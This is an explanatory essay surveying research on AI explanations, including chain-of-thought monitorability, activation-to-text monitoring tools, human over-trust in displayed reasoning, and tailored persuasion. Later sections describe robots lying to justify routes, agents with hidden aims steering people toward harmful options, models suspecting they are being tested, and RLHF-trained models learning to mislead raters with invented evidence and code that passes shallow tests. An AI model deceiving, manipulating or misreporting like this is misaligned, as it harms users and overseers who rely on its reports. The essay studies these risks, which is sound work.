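If a predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 76% with them, the gain is 0.06 / 0.30, or 20% of its original errors. The models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Models' explanations of their own answers helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when those other models were stronger. So self-explanations seem to contain some information that another model couldn't supply from the question and answer alone.

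This is the best evidence that self-explanations improve predictions, but they achieved less than half of the possible improvement, and between 5% and 15% of them were badly misleading. The predictors were language models, whereas people have less patience and different background knowledge, and may take from an explanation only what they already believed.

Displayed reasoning is also more likely to reveal an influence on the answer when that influence takes work to use. A model can use a hint such as "the answer is C" without writing anything down. In 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, repeated the hint experiment with clues that the models had to work out, for instance through a calculation too long to do in one go. The models nearly always wrote out their use of the clue. Partly for this reason, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends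 reading traces for signs of planned misbehaviour, but it warns that the method misses some cases and may stop working as models change.

This argument applies only to steps a model can't do without writing them out, and there are fewer of these with each generation. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Hard problems also contain easy parts. A trace may include a long calculation in full because the model needs to write it out, but omit the choice of which figures to use.

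People are also far from perfect at explaining themselves. In a 1977 study by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and most talked about the quality of the knit or the material. It would be unreasonable to demand that a language model explain itself better than people can. But people have learned from experience how far to trust each other's explanations. They know, for example, that a guest who says he is leaving early because of a headache may just be bored. They have much less practice with models, whose mistakes about themselves may follow no pattern people recognise.

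### Turning internal activity into text

Researchers who don't want to rely on what a model writes can look at its activations, the numbers it computes between reading a text and producing the next word. They can use a probe to answer one question, chosen in advance, from these activations. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Park and colleagues used one probe to predict the right answer to a multiple-choice question and another to predict which answer the model would choose. The two predictions didn't always match, so a model may have information about the right answer and still argue for a wrong one. Changing the activations to align the two predictions removed the mismatch.

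Other tools are more open-ended. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that shows which concepts a model represents partway through its computation, including intermediate results in its reasoning. But a list of concepts doesn't show how they relate to each other.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, produce whole sentences. Their method starts with two copies of the model they want to study. The first receives an activation, h, and writes a description of it. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the original numbers, giving ĥ. Training rewards both copies for making ĥ as close as possible to h, so the description has to carry information about the activation. They measure success as

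variance explained = 1 − (average squared distance between h and ĥ) / (average squared distance between h and the average activation)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. The trained versions scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions do not capture 20% to 40% of the variation.

The researchers checked some of the descriptions by experiment. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. At the end of that line, before Claude had started the next, the description already mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to Claude's activation. Claude's second line then ended in "mouse" or "house", though only about half the time, and the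 change sometimes produced strange results. This is a version of the editing test that alters the model's internal computation instead of its written reasoning.

The descriptions have also revealed reasons that appeared nowhere in a model's text. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it suspected the user's first language was Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. According to a summary by Noqta, the descriptions also showed an unstated suspicion of being tested in about 16% of tests involving destructive code and 26% of coding benchmark questions, but in under 1% of real conversations. The same summary reports that AI auditors looking for a hidden flaw in a deliberately misaligned model succeeded 12–15% of the time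 with the descriptions and less than 3% without them.

These descriptions also need to be tested for faithfulness, because they sometimes contain false details, such as naming a particular king when the text mentioned only his dynasty. The researchers found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. The main reward depends on how well the second copy can reconstruct the numbers from a description, not on whether the description is readable or true. The descriptions are readable largely because the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. The style of those summaries persisted, and it is part of what makes the descriptions convincing.

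Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more effort into tools like these than into a complete account of how its models work, which has proved difficult. Lindsey writes that translating activations into text is proving practical and that Anthropic already uses such tools in monitoring its models, but that they aren't reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The need for them is growing as traces like GPT-6 Astra's become harder to monitor. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly warns that some of the most useful ways of monitoring AI systems could become less effective as the systems develop.

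Anyone can try the descriptions on some open models, but users of commercial products see only the usual trace or summary. They can still run a rough version of the editing test by changing the question. If an assistant recommends a flat because of its short commute, the user can ask again with the commute doubled. If the assistant recommends the flat just as strongly, the commute probably mattered less than the explanation suggested.

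## Over-trust: how displayed reasoning changes reliance

Most users decide whether to accept an answer by reading it and glancing at the reasoning beside it. Few test the reasoning by changing the question and asking again. In most experiments, people accept more answers when they can see reasoning. This helps if the additional answers they accept are right, but some of them are usually wrong.

### Why right and wrong answers need separate scores

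Let a be the share of a system's answers that are right, r the share of right answers that people accept, and w the share of wrong answers that they accept. If people only have to accept or reject each answer, the share they judge correctly is

a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

Suppose people accept 60% of an AI system's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, and an explanation raises both figures by 15 percentage points. They are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their overall accuracy may still change, depending on how often the system is right.

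| Share of the system's answers that are right | Correct judgments without the explanation | Correct judgments with it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 71% |
| 50% | 55% | 55% |
| 30% | 53% | 47% |

A researcher who tested only the best system would conclude that the explanation helps, and one who tested only the worst that it does harm. But in all three cases, people just accept the system's answer more often. Average accuracy can therefore hide over-trust, especially with a good system.

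### How much more people agree

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, studied what happens when people have information the AI lacks. They had 752 people play hiring managers. Each candidate was rated from 1 to 5 on education, experience and personality fit, and a formula with weights of 1, 1.2 and 1.5 determined who was likely to be a good hire. The AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, never received the ratings for personality fit, which counted most. Participants saw those ratings only for the last 20 of the 40 candidates, and the researchers told them that the AI still didn't have them.

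A candidate with ratings of 4, 4 and 1 scores 10.3 on this formula, while a candidate with three 3s scores 11.1. The AI receives only the two 4s and may well recommend hiring. Someone who also sees the 1 has good reason to overrule that recommendation.

Participants made their own decision about each candidate, saw the AI's recommendation, and then decided again. One group saw no reasoning, one saw brief reasoning, and one saw extensive reasoning with three lines of argument that all led to the same recommendation.

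| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, first 20 candidates (%) | 88.7 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Agreement with the AI, last 20 candidates (%) | 77.3 | 81.3 | 81.7 |
| Accuracy gained once people saw personality fit (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

With the extra ratings, everyone became more accurate and agreed with the AI less. But people who saw reasoning agreed with it about four points more often than those who didn't, and gained significantly less from what they knew. The length of the reasoning did not significantly affect agreement.

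Over-trust explains only part of the smaller gain. The gain is measured as accuracy on the last 20 candidates minus accuracy on the first 20. For the first 20, the AI was a better judge than the participants, and Chen and colleagues report that following it more made people slightly more accurate, so participants who saw its reasoning started out more accurate and had less room to improve. The agreement figures also combine right and wrong recommendations. The clearest sign of over-trust is that people knew what the AI was missing and still agreed with it more when they saw its reasoning.

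In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional model. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Participants first saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. They followed it significantly more often when it came with a neutrally worded explanation, but they were no more accurate. An unplanned analysis suggested that this was because reliance on wrong predictions had risen at least as much as reliance on right ones.

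*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same result from a field experiment, in which 228 evaluators screened 48 entries to a competition for ideas on fairer access to health care. Some worked without AI, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some also saw its reasons. Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with either kind of AI help made better decisions than those without it. Those who saw reasons followed the AI more often than those who saw only recommendations, but their decisions were no better.

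The researchers have since revised the paper. According to *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), the new version reports that recommendations without explanations improved decisions, but recommendations with explanations did not, because people followed too many mistaken recommendations to reject. A recommendation to reject counted as mistaken if an independent panel of experts would have let the entry through, which doesn't prove that the idea was good. The two versions seem to differ on whether explained recommendations are better than no AI at all, but neither found any benefit from adding reasons to a recommendation.

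### How many wrong answers people accept

To measure this, Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. They earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer, one saw the reasoning trace, and one saw a summary of the trace. The fourth saw a one-sided post-hoc explanation, which argued that the answer was right, and the fifth saw a two-sided one, which gave reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong.

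The paper reports each group's accuracy and its recall, which is the share of right answers people accepted. Because half the answers were right, accuracy is the average of the right answers accepted and the wrong answers rejected. The share of wrong answers people accepted is therefore

recall + 100 − 2 × accuracy

| What people saw | Right answers accepted (%) | Accuracy (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
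|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.9 | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| Summary | 64.6 | 56.2 | 52.2 |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0 | 58.3 | 58.4 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7 | 60.4 | 46.9 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and make people accept answers whether or not the answers are right. Their figures don't support this for traces, which helped if anything. People who saw a trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, but only 2 points more of the wrong ones. The paper also reports acceptance of wrong answers directly, with slightly different figures, and there the two rates are nearly the same (54.2% for the answer alone and 54.0% for traces).

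The researchers' main measure is "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. On this measure too, people who saw only the answer did worst, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% for those who saw traces and 43.9% for those who saw one-sided explanations. Palod and colleagues attribute this to participants' limited knowledge, which left them mostly guessing when they saw only an answer.

With about 100 judgments of wrong answers per group, each figure could easily be off by 10 points. The significance tests compare the other groups only with the two-sided group, so none of them compares traces or summaries with the answer alone. Compared with people who saw two-sided explanations, people who saw one-sided ones accepted significantly more wrong answers, and people who saw only the answer were significantly less accurate overall. The experiment therefore gives some evidence against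 one-sided explanations, but it doesn't show that traces or summaries cause over-trust.

A medical experiment shows more clearly that explanations can persuade people whether the AI is right or wrong. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes the experiment, published in *Nature Medicine*, in which people diagnosed skin conditions from pictures. When the AI was wrong, its answer alone reduced the accuracy of people without medical training by 14.6%, and adding a written explanation increased the drop to 21.1%. When the AI was right, the explanation helped them more than the answer alone did. Physicians were much harder to mislead. Explanations didn't make them significantly more accurate than the AI's answer alone, but did make their confidence a better indicator of whether they were right.

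### Puzzles and arguments

The effect of an explanation also depends on the kind of problem. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments to compare visual puzzles, in which people worked out which shape completed a pattern, with verbal logic questions from the American law-school admission test. In both experiments, the AI was right about six problems and wrong about four.

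The researchers measured error recovery, which means rejecting the AI's wrong answer and finding the right one. This is harder than just rejecting the wrong answer, especially when there are several others to choose from.

On the visual puzzles, people recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors when they saw a written explanation and 37.5% when they saw the probability the AI gave to each option. The gap is uncertain because each group had only 20 people and the test across all four kinds of AI help narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). The two groups also saw different wrong answers, because the explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from DCNet, a program built for these puzzles. Claude's wrong answers may have been more tempting. Seeing the AI's answer more than doubled people's accuracy, but no type of extra information improved it significantly further.

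In a smaller experiment on the same kind of puzzle, 27 participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer, but it rose significantly after the explanation.

The results for verbal logic were very different.

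| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Errors recovered from (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5's explanation | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
| Probabilities | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |

People who saw GPT-5's explanations accepted more right answers and recovered from more errors. They were the only group to do better than the AI, which was right 60% of the time, but they still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes. Their advantage in error recovery is less certain than their clear advantage in overall accuracy, because the paper reports identical test results for both measures, and one of them may be a copying mistake.

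Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit written problems. Someone who reads that an argument confuses "some" with "all" can check the argument for that mistake. With a visual puzzle, they have to turn a sentence about rotating shapes back into a picture. But the two experiments used different models, and Claude sometimes had trouble even counting the shapes, so its explanations of the puzzles may just have been worse.

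### Which flaws people notice

Readers can only use an explanation to catch an error if something in it looks wrong. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested which flaws people notice. Each of 800 participants saw a picture, a short description of a moral situation, and an AI model's reasoning about whether someone's behaviour was acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and put one of three kinds of flaw in the rest: the omission of an important step or fact, a contradiction of something else in the reasoning, or a hallucinated detail that isn't in the picture or the text.

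| Flaw | Said there was an error (%) | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed most contradictions and hallucinations, and trusted the model less when the reasoning contained them. This is less alarming than the researchers' summary that people trust verdicts they agree with regardless of flaws in the reasoning. Omissions are the bigger problem. For example, the reasoning might justify someone taking a sandwich from an office fridge without mentioning the name on the wrapper. Most people missed such gaps, and Park and colleagues found that omissions are also the most common flaw in the reasoning these models normally produce.

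The researchers also varied the tone by adding words such as "might" and "perhaps" or "definitely" and "obvious". Compared with a neutral tone, a confident one lowered the odds that people would report an error by about 39%, but it didn't change how much they agreed with the verdict or said they trusted the model. A survey about trust would have missed the effect. The estimate includes cases where the reasoning had no flaws, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms.

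Contradictions in an explanation can warn users that the answer may be wrong. Some of the explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment happened to contradict themselves, and people relied on wrong answers less when they saw one of these than when they saw a consistent explanation or none. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, so the result depends on a few questions.

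Participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment also seem to have doubted answers when the traces made no sense to them, often with good reason. After each problem, they said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. When a trace had helped, they accepted 86.7% of answers and were right in 55.8% of their judgments. When it hadn't, they accepted 35.6% and were right in 66.7%. They found one-sided explanations helpful 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for traces, although another model had written the explanations without seeing how the answer came about. Rewriting a confused trace as a clear explanation can therefore remove signs that the answer may be wrong.

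### Why explanations persuade

One possible reason is that checking an argument is tiring. Kim and colleagues note that people may rely on shortcuts, such as how expert a text sounds, or assume that a system that explains itself must be trustworthy. The innovation evaluators' mouse movements give this some support. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), an earlier paper on the same experiment, Lane and colleagues report that evaluators who clicked more on a recommendation to reject an entry on factual grounds were more likely to overrule it. But they may have clicked more because they already had doubts.

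Laziness can't fully explain over-trust. Participants in the hiring task had already made their own decisions, and the buttons stayed locked for five seconds at each stage to keep them from rushing. They still agreed with the AI more when they saw its reasoning.

Fluent text may also be persuasive in itself, but the evidence is mixed. When Marusich and colleagues had GPT-4o write neutral, persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations, the neutral ones raised reliance the most. The extreme ones made people slower to decide, perhaps because the exaggerated language put them off. Longer reasoning didn't increase agreement in the hiring task either. However, Lane and colleagues found that evaluators followed the AI more when its reasons were more persuasive and more consistent across criteria. It seems that an explanation has to sound reasonable to have much effect, but that further polish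 adds little.

A third reason is that many explanations give readers nothing to check. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who argued in 2024 that explanations rarely help people and AI do better together than either would alone, because explanations seldom let people verify the AI's answer. Even a faithful explanation can fail in this way. If a system says it valued a house at €400,000 because similar houses nearby sold for that much, that may be true, but a buyer who can't see those sales is no better able to judge the figure.

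This account fits the widest range of results. Physicians can compare an explanation with what they know about skin, while most other people can't. Readers can check the answer to a logic question against the text in front of them. People can find a contradiction by rereading and a hallucination by looking at the picture, but an omission gives them nothing to check. Showing innovation evaluators the AI's reasons made no difference when it judged an entry on factual criteria. On matters of opinion, where there was no fact to look up, evaluators who saw reasons followed the AI 12 percentage points more often. Experts were affected as much as non-experts.

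The hiring task fits too. The AI's reasoning about education and experience could be sound, so checking it would reveal no mistake. The problem was that it left out personality fit. Participants knew this, but they had to remember it while reading a sensible argument about the other factors.

### Arguments on both sides

Two-sided explanations had the best results in Palod and colleagues' experiment. People who saw them accepted right answers about 7 percentage points more often, and wrong answers 6 points less often, than people who saw only the answer. The difference in overall accuracy was statistically significant, but the difference on wrong answers alone was not.

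Compared with people who saw traces, people who saw both sides accepted wrong answers 8.3 points less often, but also accepted right answers 8.3 points less often. They were more sceptical but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is an improvement where accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, as is often the case in medicine, but a developer could get much the same result by telling people to be careful.

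The arguments against an answer may have been too general to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In the paper's example, the model has correctly solved an integral. The argument against its solution is that someone could forget to halve the result or get a sign wrong, with no example of such a mistake in the solution itself. The same could be said of almost any integral. Objections help people judge an answer only if they are more convincing when the answer is wrong.

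### Stating uncertainty

A system can also display its confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. People tended to overestimate the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. When the wording of the explanation matched the model's confidence, people's confidence was closer to the model's actual accuracy, and they were more likely to be more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one. The researchers found this by selecting the matching explanations from an experiment they had already run. People were still usually less well calibrated than the model.

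Showing the model's probabilities can only help if the model is less confident when it is wrong. In the visual puzzles, the probabilities were often spread over several options, which gave people a useful warning. In the logic questions, GPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, and people who saw its probabilities did no better than those who saw only the answer.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated how well software could use the probabilities on the visual puzzles. It would accept the AI's answer whenever the most likely option was far enough ahead of the next, and otherwise keep the person's answer. This would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the people who saw the probabilities. The calculation is based on those people's answers, and the researchers haven't tested the rule on a new group, but it suggests that people don't make full use of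 the probabilities they see.

Even perfectly calibrated probabilities don't identify which answers are wrong. If a system gives ten answers and correctly assigns each a 70% chance of being right, the reader should expect about three errors but needs other evidence to find them.

### Linking to sources

Sources can provide this evidence. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links to sources increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. A remedy should do both. Of the other remedies covered here, only two-sided explanations did both compared with an answer alone, and that experiment was much smaller.

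Sources work best if people open them and find something relevant. In an earlier study that the researchers cite, people rarely clicked on the links in AI search results. Someone who takes a row of links as proof may trust the answer more than before. Systems also sometimes cite pages that don't exist or don't support the systems' claims. A short quotation from the source next to the claim would save the reader a click, but the system would still choose what to quote.

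### Deciding first

Making people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's is a "cognitive forcing function", a feature designed to make them think instead of accepting advice automatically. *Justified or Just Convincing?* cites research in which such measures reduced over-reliance without making reliance more appropriate, because people rejected more of the AI's right answers as well as more of its wrong ones.

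The hiring task shows that deciding first isn't enough to prevent over-trust. Deciding first may still reduce it, but we can't tell from this task because every participant decided before seeing the AI's recommendation.

How sure people are of their first answer may also affect how much they rely on the AI. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment with 27 people, those who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence in their own was lowest, and 35.9% of the time when it was highest. High confidence protects people from bad advice if their confidence is justified, but makes them ignore good advice if it isn't.

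### When displayed reasoning helps

Displayed reasoning helps most when readers can compare it with something other than the answer, such as a text, a picture, a reliable source or their own expertise. It also has to leave signs of possible errors visible. Suppose an assistant tells a self-employed translator that she can deduct part of her rent on her taxes. If it quotes the rule and shows the floor area it used for her office, she can read the rule and measure the room. If it only explains in general terms why home offices are deductible, she will probably feel more confident without knowing whether her office qualifies.

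Reasoning that nobody can check mostly persuades people. This can improve the decisions of someone who knows less than the system and would otherwise ignore good advice. People who saw only GPT-5's answers to the logic questions accepted fewer than two-thirds of the right ones, so they could have gained a lot by trusting it more. Persuasion does the most harm when the person being persuaded is the only one who could catch a mistake, as in the hiring task.

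In such cases, the display should probably remind people what the system didn't consider. In the hiring task, for example, a line beside each recommendation could read "personality fit not considered". Chen and colleagues didn't test this, but it would be easy to add and would show people an omission they usually miss.

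## Manipulation: explanations tailored to persuade

The explanations in these experiments persuaded people although everyone saw much the same text. A system that knows what a user cares about can choose the reasons most likely to persuade them. A letting agent who notices that a couple keep asking about schools will start with the school and may never mention the damp. But the agent could use the same knowledge to answer their questions better, so a ban on tailoring would also rule out good explanations.

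### What makes influence manipulative

Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, reviews the main proposals and finds counterexamples to each of the popular ones.

Two proposed definitions of manipulation have counterexamples. The best-known defines it as hidden influence, which the target doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice. But a house buyer may know why the estate agent has filled the kitchen with the smell of fresh cookies and still be swayed by it, and plenty of harmless influence also goes unnoticed. The other defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, for instance by making someone feel guilty. But people also accept what a reliable friend tells them without much deliberation, which isn't normally called manipulation.

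Under a third proposal, a manipulator intends to induce an error, such as a false belief or an inappropriate desire. This fits scams well but not cases where nobody intends to mislead. For example, a shop owner might let software test several web pages and keep whichever sells most, and that page may be misleading.

Klenk prefers a criterion of indifference, under which influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and the choice of method isn't explained by the aim of revealing reasons to the person. One possible test is to compare what the system said with what it would have said if its aim had been to reveal reasons. Klenk admits that the criterion needs more detail and might classify all generative AI as manipulative, which would be useless.

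In the earlier example, the assistant recommends a flat mainly for its price but mentions the commute first because the user cares most about commuting. The user doesn't know about the change of emphasis, so the influence is hidden. It doesn't obviously bypass reason, since the user may think carefully about the commute, but it does induce an error about why the assistant chose the flat. If the developer chose this order because it makes people accept more recommendations, the influence also meets Klenk's criterion.

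A physician who explains a diagnosis in simpler words to a patient than to a colleague changes the vocabulary and the amount of detail, but not the reasons for the diagnosis. One way to tell this apart from manipulation is to ask whether the listener would be right about what could change the answer. A patient who hears that a blood test showed a kidney problem can infer that a normal result would have pointed to a different diagnosis. A flat hunter who is told that a flat was recommended for its short commute, when the real reason was something else, will wrongly expect a longer commute to rule the flat out.

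### Showing people their own criteria

Yang, Kagawa and Baba tested explanations like the flat hunter's on 167 people in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* (2026). The three tasks were predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, and whether someone would want to date a person again.

Participants first made decisions without AI, and the researchers used these to estimate how much each person relied on each criterion. In the main part, participants decided on 50 cases, each time giving their own answer, seeing the AI's prediction and an explanation, and then deciding again. The predictions were always the AI's real ones. Only the weights in the explanation changed, and the researchers didn't tell participants about this until afterwards:

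displayed weights = α × (user's weights) + (1 − α) × (AI's weights)

When α is 0, the explanation shows what the AI relied on. When α is 1, it shows users their own criteria.

Suppose the flat hunter gives the commute a weight of 0.6 and the size and price 0.2 each, while the AI gives the commute 0.1, the size 0.3 and the price 0.6. With α at 0.75, the displayed weight of the commute is (0.75 × 0.6) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.475. The table shows the result for each of the five values of α in the experiment.

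| α | Commute | Size | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.275 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.350 | 0.250 | 0.400 |
| 0.75 | 0.475 | 0.225 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

At 0.75, the factor that the AI weighs least comes first. At 0.25, the order is still correct and only the proportions are wrong, which would be much harder to object to.

In the income task, people agreed with the AI significantly more often when α was 0.75 or higher. In the dating task, an α of 0.25 was enough. In the reoffending task, agreement didn't change significantly, but people trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with it, especially when α was 0.75 or higher. Yang and colleagues also found that alignment made participants more uniformly susceptible, reducing differences that might otherwise protect some of them.

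The change in emphasis was unrelated to whether the AI was right, and it removed information that could have helped people decide when to overrule the AI. The result for reoffending is only partly reassuring, because people who kept to their own judgment over 50 cases may not do so after a year of using such a system at work and trusting it too much.

Once participants knew about the adjustment, 71.8% objected to it for the reoffending task. They were more accepting of it for subjective, low-stakes decisions such as dating, which is also where the smallest adjustment had worked. People's willingness to accept tailoring is therefore a poor indicator of how well they can resist it. Participants expected disclosure in all three tasks. For reoffending, 95.2% called it necessary and 64.7% said it should be mandatory.

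### Corrections that need not be true

Yang and colleagues distorted the AI's reasons but not the facts of the case. Model reconciliation can distort the facts too, if its corrections no longer have to match the system's own model. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) point out in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* that the search for corrections can then find false statements that explain a plan more briefly than the truth would.

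The robot that must report two blocked corridors to justify its 20-metre route could lie instead. If both corridors start behind the same door, it could say that the door is locked, which is false but justifies the route in one statement. With a penalty of b per statement, as before, the lie's total is 20 + b. This is always lower than the total for the honest explanation (20 + 2b) or the honest compromise (22 + b), and it is lower than the total for taking the expected route without explaining (25) as long as b is below 5.

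Finding a good lie can take more work than finding an honest explanation. An honest robot chooses only among the real differences between its map and the commander's, but a robot that lies can change anything on the map. If a map has 100 items that can each be true or false, there are about 10³⁰ ways to alter it. Sreedharan and colleagues conclude that telling the truth may take less computation. They also note that even a minimal honest explanation could count as a lie by omission, since it may rely on the commander's false beliefs without correcting them.

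Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people what they thought of such behaviour in an imagined search of a damaged building. In the scenario about white lies, the real reason for a roundabout route is several piles of rubble, but the teammate would be satisfied with one false statement, that a door is blocked. One group imagined telling the lie to a human teammate, another judged a robot that told it to a human, and a third imagined telling it to a robot.

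People were fairly open to the lie, and support was highest, at about 60%, among those who imagined lying to a robot. When the researchers added that the teammate would probably find out, support disappeared in the two groups with a human teammate. Across all the scenarios, many people were clearly for or against the lie, and few were in between.

The study provides little evidence about whether people would accept lies from their own assistants. Participants did not have to imagine being deceived, and the scenario assumed that the lie would help. Someone who approves of telling a robot a helpful lie may feel differently on learning that their own map is wrong.

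Participants were more comfortable with an explanation that was true but had played no part in the planning, namely that the two halves of the building don't connect on the upper side. Only 15% of those with a human teammate objected to it. The commander would at least have an accurate map, even if she misunderstood how the robot had chosen its route.

White lies have a longer history in medicine, which Chakraborti and Kambhampati discuss. Doctors have defended placebos and the withholding of bad news as good for the patient, but support for both has declined among doctors and patients. The philosopher Sissela Bok wrote of "cumulative harm", because each deception depends on trust that deceptions in general erode. This concern is stronger for an assistant with millions of users, who can compare what it told them. Sreedharan and colleagues add that a robot may be mistaken about the facts or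 about what would help, and that a teammate may forgive an honest mistake more easily than a lie that went wrong.

### Deceptive explanations and hidden aims

Valdemar Danry and colleagues studied explanations written to support false claims. Nearly 1,200 people judged news headlines with help from an AI system that sometimes deliberately mislabeled them. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did, and they increased belief in false headlines more than a wrong label alone did. A tendency to think things through didn't reliably protect people. The explanations were less convincing when the stated reason didn't logically support the conclusion, a flaw readers can find without knowing any facts about the story.

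In a conversation, the system can also respond to a person's doubts. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed imaginary financial or emotional decisions with an AI agent. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying an unnecessarily expensive product or blaming oneself for a conflict. A neutral agent tried to help, a manipulative agent secretly aimed to promote a harmful option, and a third agent had the same kind of aim plus a set of established psychological tactics.

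| Result | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to a harmful option, financial (%) | 28.3 | 61.4 | 59.6 |
| Moved to a harmful option, emotional (%) | 12.8 | 42.3 | 41.5 |
| Moved to the best option, financial (%) | 31.7 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Found the agent helpful, financial (%) | 97.5 | 86.8 | 78.9 |
| Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, financial (%) | 0 | 13.2 | 28.9 |

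The paper's abstract gives somewhat different figures for the first row (35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the agent with only a hidden aim), but the gap is large either way.

The tactics didn't lead more people to harmful options, and in financial decisions they seem to have made more people suspicious. Most people still found the manipulative agents helpful. So a developer who looks only for known tricks, such as false urgency or guilt, could miss an agent that sounds ordinary but gives advice that serves someone other than the user.

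The choices were hypothetical, and people might be more careful with their own money. The researchers also told the agents to manipulate, so the results show what such an agent can do to people but not how often commercial assistants manipulate them. The results also don't isolate the effect of explanations, because the agents could use any tactic in the conversation.

### Persuasion learned from approval

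A model can also learn to persuade without being told to. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards a model for responses that people rate highly, or that a second model predicts they would rate highly. If raters approve of wrong answers that sound right, the training rewards the model as much for these as for correct ones.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect with two small models. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. They paid people to judge the models' outputs before and after training, allowing three minutes per story question and ten per program. They trained the story model in two ways, one using ratings of arguments about similar questions and the other using general ratings from a public chatbot comparison site.

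| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers people accepted before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Story questions, general chatbot ratings | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6 | 47.9 |

People approved of the trained models' work more often, although it was hardly more accurate. The story model learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers and to invent more convincing evidence, including statistics. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests people thought to try. People spent slightly longer checking these programs than the earlier ones but made more mistakes.

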